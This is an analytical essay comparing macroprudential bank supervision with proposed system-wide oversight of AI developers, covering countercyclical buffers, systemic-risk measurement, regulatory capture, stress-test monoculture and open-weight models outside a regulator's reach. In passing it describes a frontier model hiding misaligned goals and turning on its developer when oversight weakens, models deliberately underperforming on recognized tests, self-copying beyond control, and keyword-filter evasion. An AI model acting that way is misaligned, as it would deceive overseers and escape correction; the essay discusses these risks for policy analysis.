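The Dodd-Frank Act instructs regulators to make capital requirements rise in good times and fall in bad ones. The Fed adopted the countercyclical buffer in 2013 but had never raised it above zero by early 2024, despite the unusually long expansion of the 2010s.

Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, said in 2021 that the Fed does not use such tools because it doubted it would succeed every time in "picking the exact right time to intervene in markets". The timing is difficult, but keeping the buffer at zero is also a decision about timing. If banks don't build up the buffer in a boom, there is none to release in a downturn.

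Officials also have a personal reason to wait. If they raise the buffer, banks and borrowers will immediately blame them for slower growth. The benefit, a milder crisis than would otherwise have occurred, comes years later, perhaps when someone else is in charge. Kress and Zhang would therefore let a formula set the buffer, using measures such as lending relative to GDP and property prices. Officials could override the formula, but they would have to act to keep the buffer low, whereas now it stays low if they do nothing.

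### Priorities that change with elections

During the first Trump administration, regulators weakened capital and liquidity rules and softened the stress tests, particularly for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Fed had begun building stress-test models that would include fire sales and other second-round effects, but stopped after the 2016 election. The Office of Financial Research lost funding and staff, regained some of both under President Biden, and has since shrunk again. FSOC's guidance on designation has followed a similar path.

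Kress and Zhang think the macroprudential label did harm, because officials who believed the system was already well protected felt free to loosen the rules. This is hard to test, and officials who wanted lighter rules would probably have found another argument. But these reversals are especially damaging to macroprudential work because a credit boom can last longer than a presidential term, so a safeguard against it has to survive several changes of government.

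### Can anyone measure the risk of a whole system?

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, doubts that better institutions would solve the problem. He and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada think that a whole system is much harder to measure and control than a single firm. Their paper is mainly about whether financial authorities can rely on AI, but the argument applies to human supervisors too.

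A microprudential supervisor sees thousands of loans go bad every year and can learn from them, but systemic crises are rare, and each is different in its details. Before 2008, the way banks packaged risky mortgages into securities was one of a great many things supervisors might have watched, and it became obvious only afterward that they should have been watching it.

Analysts can also learn little from past data about how people will behave in a panic. Danielsson and Uthemann distinguish exogenous risk, which analysts can estimate from past prices, from endogenous risk, which includes second-round effects such as fire sales. Endogenous risk does most of the damage in a crisis and is nearly invisible beforehand. Danielsson (2025) writes in *AI and financial stability* that how firms and authorities will react stays hidden until the stress arrives.

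Once regulators use a statistic to control banks, banks adjust their behavior and the statistic loses its meaning, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. The banks that grew more alike under the stress tests are a plausible example. The goal of macroprudential supervision is also vague. A rule for one bank can specify a ratio, but an official told to "prevent serious crises" still has to decide in an emergency which firm to save, and politicians may change that decision.

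Because financial crises are rare, even a fairly accurate indicator can give mostly false warnings. Suppose an indicator gives a warning before 90 percent of crises, and also in 10 percent of calm years. Over 430 years, a country would have about 10 crises and 420 calm years. The indicator would give nine correct warnings and 42 false ones, so an official would be right to suspect that any given warning was false.

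Supervisors can reduce the danger of a financial crisis without predicting what will cause it. Danielsson and Uthemann write that the same weaknesses lie behind every crisis: heavy borrowing, a rush for safety under stress, and a system too opaque for firms to trust each other. Supervisors can limit borrowing and make exposures visible in advance. Counterparty limits and central clearing, for example, reduce the damage from a large firm's failure whatever the reason for it.

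Supervision may also be worthwhile even if most alarms are false. If tightening a rule reduces credit growth by 0.6 percentage points, a country could tighten five times for every crisis it softens and still be much better off, because a severe crisis can cost trillions of dollars. This calculation is rough, and Araujo and colleagues found that tightening slightly reduced economic activity in the short run.

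The three episodes weaken Danielsson's case as well. The banks' dependence on uninsured deposits was in their reports, and the hoarding of 2020 followed published warnings. Only Archegos was hidden, and regulators could have seen it by requiring banks to report their swaps. Kress and Zhang similarly think that a well-funded Office of Financial Research could supply most of the data regulators lack. Still, as Danielsson would surely answer, the important warning is easier to pick out afterward.

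Because they doubt that anyone can measure systemic risk well, some economists would rather have simple rules and a lot of capital. Andrew Haldane, a former chief economist of the Bank of England, warned that "you do not fight complexity with complexity". Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig have proposed that banks have equity equal to 20 to 30 percent of their total assets.

The arithmetic of a fire sale supports their case. The bank in the original example, with a 5 percent requirement, had to sell assets worth 19 after losing 1. With a 30 percent requirement, it would have to sell only about 2.3, because each unit of equity supports only about 3.3 of assets. A strict enough microprudential rule would therefore remove most of the second-round effect.

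A 30 percent capital rule would do less well in a panic like that of March 2020. To buy $10 of Treasuries, a bank at its minimum would need $3 of new capital, compared with $0.50 under a 5 percent rule. Banks would have had even more reason to stop buying, unless the rule exempted Treasuries or banks held capital well above the minimum.

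## Whether the argument from finance to AI holds

The argument for macroprudential supervision of AI developers has four premises.

1. Some serious AI risks come from links and similarities between developers, and no developer can see them alone.
2. Supervisors can measure these risks from what developers report.
3. A body that watches the whole system could act in time.
4. The benefits of such a body exceed its costs.

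Finance gives the argument only modest support, since Kress and Zhang find that most of the tools adopted after 2008 are expanded versions of older rules for individual firms. The premises therefore rest mostly on what is known about AI, though some tools would still be useful if one or two premises were false.

### One developer may be enough

A commentary on interest.co.nz, a New Zealand news site, compares the AI industry to the financial system before 2008. A few companies dominate the market, the large ones have deep ties to each other, and critical infrastructure has single points of failure. These are good reasons to expect outages and financial trouble to spread, but a single company may be enough to cause the outcomes people fear most.

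Mehta's own threat stories illustrate the problem, because only one of them depends on there being several developers. In that one, developers race each other and their systems interact in ways that nobody can keep up with. In the other, a single frontier model quietly pursues the wrong goals, gains influence, and turns against its developer when oversight weakens. Mehta's defenses against this second threat are to test how robustly the model behaves and to let people report warning signs to an independent group, and both would work even if only one AI company existed.

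In the earlier example of five developers, removing the shared cause would lower the yearly chance of at least one serious failure only from 8.1 to 7.8 percent. Halving the risk specific to each developer would lower that chance to 4.3 percent. Removing the shared cause would be the better choice only if that cause accounted for more than about 70 percent of each developer's risk.

This is a strong argument for putting firm-level oversight first where one failure could be catastrophic, but a weaker one against looking at the whole system. Fixing one shared tool may be far easier than halving the risk at five companies. Someone also has to add up the remaining risk to judge whether 4.3 percent is tolerable. A race can also raise the risk at every developer at once, and an examiner inside one company can do little about that.

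The second half of the premise is too strong. A developer can try a new jailbreak on its rivals' public models without anyone's help, and the testing firm Irregular knew that several of its clients had the same problem. A developer still can't see its rivals' internal models, suppliers or undisclosed incidents.

In finance, links and similarities also reinforce each other. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020) describes research on German banks, which lend more to banks that resemble them. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of similarity raises lending between two banks by 31 percent. A shock that hits both borrower and lender therefore also threatens the debt between them.

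AI developers have few debts of this kind, and nearly all the channels described earlier come from things developers share, such as training data and cloud providers. Finance's methods for finding common exposures should therefore be more useful for AI than its methods for tracing contagion.

### No balance sheet and no price

Mehta concedes that the comparison with bank regulation breaks down in four places.

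| In finance | Among AI developers | Premise affected |
|---|---|---|
| Assets equal debts plus equity, so auditors can check that accounts add up | Capability has no such identity | 2 |
| Markets continuously reprice a bank's risk | No market does this for the harm a developer might cause | 2 |
| Credit cycles last for years | Capabilities change within weeks to quarters | 3 |
| A central bank can lend freely in a panic | Nobody can do the equivalent once a misaligned system spreads | 3 |

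If bank A reports lending 10 to bank B, B's accounts should show a debt of 10. If they show 7, an auditor knows something is wrong. When a developer reports that its model succeeds at 40 percent of hacking tasks, there is no reason to expect a matching figure in another company's records. The same model might succeed at 60 percent with better tools. Mehta also cites evidence that some models can deliberately do worse on tests they recognize, a difficulty that auditors of bank loans do not face.

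The lack of a market price for AI risk matters less. Crockett observed that indicators of risk tend to look best near the peak of a boom, so market prices would probably have reassured supervisors at the wrong time. Good accounts don't guarantee that supervisors can see risk across the system either. Danielsson and Uthemann note that nobody had an overview of the whole structured credit market in 2008, and that rules still prevent authorities, and sometimes even departments of the same central bank, from sharing data with each other.

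However, much of what an AI data office would collect has nothing to do with capability, and some of it can be checked against another company's records. A cloud company's invoices should agree with the computing that a developer reports buying, and a testing firm's client list should agree with the developers' lists of testers. An auditor could compare these records much as they would compare a lender's and a borrower's records of a loan. Computing in a developer's own data centers is harder to check, although chip sellers' records would help. Incidents can sometimes be checked against the victim's records, but sometimes the victim doesn't know that anything happened.

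For capability itself, Nguyen and colleagues suggest certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on one test at one time. They also want any new standards body to say plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. This is sensible for overseeing a single company, but it makes aggregation harder, because a council can't add up five developers' descriptions of a good process the way it can add up their training compute.

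The second premise therefore holds well for suppliers, partly for incidents, and poorly for the thing supervisors would most like to measure.

### Months instead of years

The speed of AI progress is a more serious difficulty. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. Suppose developers report once a quarter, analysts need a month to study the reports, the council takes two weeks to make a recommendation, and the regulator takes a month to act. If something changes just after a reporting date, the response comes about five and a half months later, when models can handle tasks twice as long. If developers also got a year's notice of stricter requirements, as banks usually do with the countercyclical buffer, the tasks would become about 4.5 times longer during that year alone.

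Mehta's rule would tighten controls as soon as a model crosses a danger threshold, which would help with dangers defined in advance. Responding to a shared weakness that nobody has thought of would still require the slower process.

Governments can act quickly against one company, as with the June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5. The German broadcaster DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

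In the Fable 5 case, officials had the power to act but no test results showing that older models could produce the same attack. For decisions like this, preparing good records beforehand matters more than voting quickly.

AI has no lender of last resort, and this objection to the analogy is harder to answer. A central bank can stop a panic because everyone wants cash and the bank can create as much as it likes. If an AI provider's data centers fail, a government could do something loosely similar by reserving computing capacity for hospitals. But if a model has copied itself to machines around the world, no official has a resource that would bring it back under control.

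Mehta rightly concludes that precautions matter even more for AI. But the point also weakens the evidence from finance, because macroprudential rules have always had the Federal Reserve as a backstop, and it intervened in both 2020 and 2023. An AI regulator that copied the rules would be relying on them more heavily than bank supervisors ever have.

So the third premise is plausible for outages, shared flaws and attacks through suppliers, where companies can still repair the damage. It is doubtful for a model that has escaped control, where a council could help only by acting before the escape.

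### Does the function transfer without the form?

Mehta anticipates the objection that, because of these differences, ratios and tiers borrowed from finance would give false assurance. A regulator could publish a safety score to two decimal places without knowing what it measures, and companies and the public might relax. Mehta replies that the proposal borrows the function of each bank rule but not its form. The metrics would first be tested in pilot exercises, and officials could correct or abandon them.

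This reply works for some tools, such as living wills. An AI developer has no deposits to protect, but planning a shutdown can reveal hidden dependencies, as it does at a bank.

The argument works less well for buffers, because their function only partly transfers. A bank with equity of 10 can absorb a loss of 10 whether it comes from mortgages, fraud or something no supervisor considered. Testing an AI model, even for a thousand hours, only makes the developer less likely to miss a flaw, provided the testers look in the right place. It doesn't absorb the damage from a flaw they miss. Isolating a model from the network is more like holding capital, because it limits many kinds of damage, but a developer can't isolate a product that millions of people use.

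Mehta would use the pilot exercises to measure things like how quickly officials sort reports and how many developers adopt a fix. These measurements are useful, but they also can't show whether a model with twice the score for potential damage would do twice the damage. Officials could reduce the danger of false assurance by publishing scores as ranges and admitting how little evidence supports them, although a range will attract less attention than a single number.

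### Capture by companies and abuse by governments

The fourth premise depends on who controls the new body. Large developers have the money to lobby it, and they employ many of the people it would want to hire. They may also welcome rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. A compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.2 percent of a $10 billion annual budget but 10 percent of a $200 million one.

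Mehta's remedies include waiting periods before officials can take jobs with developers, disclosure of private meetings, and lighter duties for small companies. Thomas relies more on board structure. Independent governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, only the board could remove them, and each would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones.

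The double vote should produce governors whom the industry respects, but it also lets the industry block anyone it finds too critical. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members of such a board gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Companies would have less reason to capture a council that only collects data and makes recommendations than a body that decides which models may go on sale, though they would still try to influence which data it collects.

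Governments can also abuse a supervisory body. Mehta fears that officials could use safety reports to spy on developers' capabilities, demand secret access to their systems, or punish companies that have fallen out of favor. A system that companies join voluntarily under one administration could become compulsory under a more hostile one without any change to its design.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon illustrates this fear. The Pentagon labeled the company a "supply-chain risk" after they disagreed about how the military could use its models, and Anthropic sued in March 2026. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports her view that the government cannot treat a security claim as "a blank check to punish and retaliate" against people who criticize it. Lin thought the Pentagon's continued efforts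 to work with Anthropic after the designation were inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. According to Fortune (2026), she found that neither the Constitution nor the statute allowed sweeping penalties based mainly on the company's criticism of the administration.

The courts disagreed. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it heard a separate challenge, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). A week after Lin's ruling, a senior Pentagon official said the designation still applied, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reports.

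An official with a grudge could use a central file of every developer's near misses to find a plausible reason to act against any of them. Besides the legal limits and expiry date described earlier, Mehta would keep model weights and user data out of the reports, but still counts abuse as a major limitation of any central coordinator.

But the Pentagon did not need such a file to act against Anthropic, so not having a data office does little to protect companies. Comparable records might even help them in court. If five developers have reported the same weakness and the government punishes only the one that criticized the government, a judge can ask why. That benefit depends on independent courts and can take months to arrive. Anthropic waited about five months for Lin's ruling.

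### Pressure to become alike

The model monoculture that worried Bernanke could also arise among AI developers. Two studies of American bank stress tests support this objection, and most other objections to the AI proposals have less support.

*The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025) finds that the largest banks' portfolios have become more alike since 2012. Banks, especially those that had done badly before, cut back on the loans that lost most in the tests. Each bank diversified in the same way as the others, so the system as a whole became more concentrated.

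*United They Fall* (Gandhi and Purnanandam, 2023) compares tested banks with untested banks, other financial firms and companies outside finance. Only the tested banks became more similar in their exposure to risk, which suggests that the economy was not making all companies more alike in those years.

Publishing stress test results can add to the pressure on banks to conform. In the theoretical model in Rhee and Dogra's *Stress tests and model monoculture* (2024), an imperfect test labels some healthy banks as risky. Banks that want to avoid the label choose portfolios that the regulator considers safe, even if others would be just as sound.

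AI developers would have the same incentive. Suppose a common test favors models that refuse any request mentioning a pathogen. A developer with a subtler safeguard, based on what the user is trying to do, might score worse and replace it with a keyword filter. If all five developers did so, an attacker who learned to avoid the keywords could get past every model.

The pressure comes mainly from attaching consequences to a known test. A joint exercise without a pass mark creates much less pressure, and supervisors can reduce it further by testing some developers' safeguards with different methods. A regulator who must decide by a published standard whether a model may go on sale cannot drop the pass mark or vary the methods. The objection is therefore much stronger against licensing and formula-based buffers than against joint exercises.

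### Developers outside the boundary

The argument from finance to AI assumes that the system covers the important developers. Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, explains that this is hard to achieve because a rule strict enough to be effective puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage, so business moves to firms just outside its scope.

Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, measured how much lending in Britain shifted to banks that the regulator's capital requirements didn't cover. The regulator set a separate requirement for each bank it covered, ranging from 8 to 23 percent of risk-weighted assets, but it couldn't do this for the local branches of foreign banks, which followed their home countries' rules. When it raised requirements, the banks it covered lent less and the foreign branches lent more, which offset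 about a third of the reduction in lending.

In AI, the competitors outside an American regime would include foreign developers and anyone using open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average gap since January at four months.

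The gap between open and closed models could shrink. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is doubtful, because the lags Raschka lists for major releases since 2024 show no clear trend.

These figures support a strong case against partial coverage. If the covered developers delay every release by 60 days while everyone else continues as before, a 93-day lead falls to 33 days. Customers who dislike the delay or the extra safeguards can switch to a model with neither. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The danger is already serious. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open model GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had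 received the update.

Supporters can answer that the lead makes partial coverage useful, because new dangers mostly appear first at a handful of companies. If one of them finds in September that its latest model can break a common type of software, defenders have until about December to prepare before anyone can download an equally capable model. They may have longer, because developers test their models internally before release. Delaying a release may also shorten the lead by less than the critic calculates. If outside developers train on the leaders' public outputs, the delay slows those developers too.

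In the British figures, two-thirds of the effect also remains. Goodhart's problem arises when rules put firms at a disadvantage. Requiring a developer to report its suppliers and take part in an exercise is some burden, but hardly enough to make its customers switch to a Chinese competitor.

A regulator can exert some control over models outside the regulatory boundary through the companies that offer them. Thomas proposes barring American cloud hosts and resellers from providing a foreign closed model until the self-regulatory body has certified it. For open-weight models, the proposal would create a public registry of versions that had passed testing and require companies using one to attest that they had not weakened its safeguards. Thomas acknowledges that this would cover businesses better than individuals.

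The Trump administration has considered milder and harsher ways to limit the use of Chinese AI models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that officials discussed making American companies publicly disclose which Chinese models they use, to discourage the practice without angering Beijing. Such disclosures would also help a data office find out how many companies depend on the same model. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) points out that an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce once people have downloaded the weights.

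In the longer run, Thomas favors having each country test its own companies' models and accept the others' approvals. The foreign branches in Britain were also supervised by their home countries, but those supervisors typically required only 8 percent capital. Mutual recognition would similarly let some companies avoid stricter tests if one country's were easier, so it needs a common minimum.

Such a minimum might spread without a treaty. *What we can learn from stress testing for AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that bank stress tests spread around the world, including to China, without explicit coordination. It attributes this largely to their early success in calming American markets. AI exercises would have to offer governments some other benefit, such as knowing how their own hospitals would cope if a provider failed. Mehta thinks agreement between the United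 States, the European Union and one other major jurisdiction would achieve a lot, but would rely on other tools, such as export controls, for developers who refuse to comply.

Partial coverage seems well worth having for tools that produce information or prepare companies for an emergency. For tools that slow developers down, how much a government can demand depends on how far those developers are ahead of the competitors it can't reach. If it demands too much, it mostly helps those competitors.

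### How much each tool depends on the premises

The table ranks the main tools from the least to the most dependent on the contested premises. The ratings are judgments.

| Tool | 1. Risks come from links and similarities | 2. Reports can measure them | 3. Officials can act in time | 4. Benefits exceed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling data | A little | Partly | A little | Partly |
| Mapping dependencies | Heavily | A little | A little | A little |
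| Joint exercises | Partly | A little | Partly | Partly |
| Designation | Partly | Partly | Partly | Heavily |
| Variable buffers | Partly | Heavily | Heavily | Heavily |

Pooling data comes first because it also shows whether the first two premises are true. If officials find no common causes in two years of incident reports, they will have learned that firm-level oversight deserves most of their attention, though the reports would still help them add up unrelated risks. The main danger is abuse by the state, which is a reason to collect supplier and incident data before the most sensitive test results.

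A map of dependencies is of little use if the first premise is false, but the evidence for that premise is strongest for shared suppliers, since one testing firm's mistake affected four developers in 2026. The map is based on contracts and invoices that an auditor can check, and suppliers change more slowly than models do.

Joint exercises don't require a measure of capability. They are useful only if companies that have prepared can respond in time, which the exercises would test. Even if the next serious failure involves only one developer, its staff will have practiced shutting down a model. The main drawbacks are the staff time required and the risk that a successful exercise makes everyone overconfident.

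Designation needs only a rough measure, because hardly anyone disputes which companies are at the frontier. It depends much more on the fourth premise, since designating a company gives officials power over it. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic is a recent example of how they might misuse that power. Judicial review, published criteria, and a rule that similar companies must receive similar treatment would help prevent misuse.

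For variable buffers to work, officials must measure how fast capability is rising, tighten the requirements before the surge is over, and resist pressure from companies that are losing their lead to uncovered competitors. Amodei's fixed waiting period avoids the difficulties of measurement and timing, but it still slows the companies that observe it, so the boundary problem remains.
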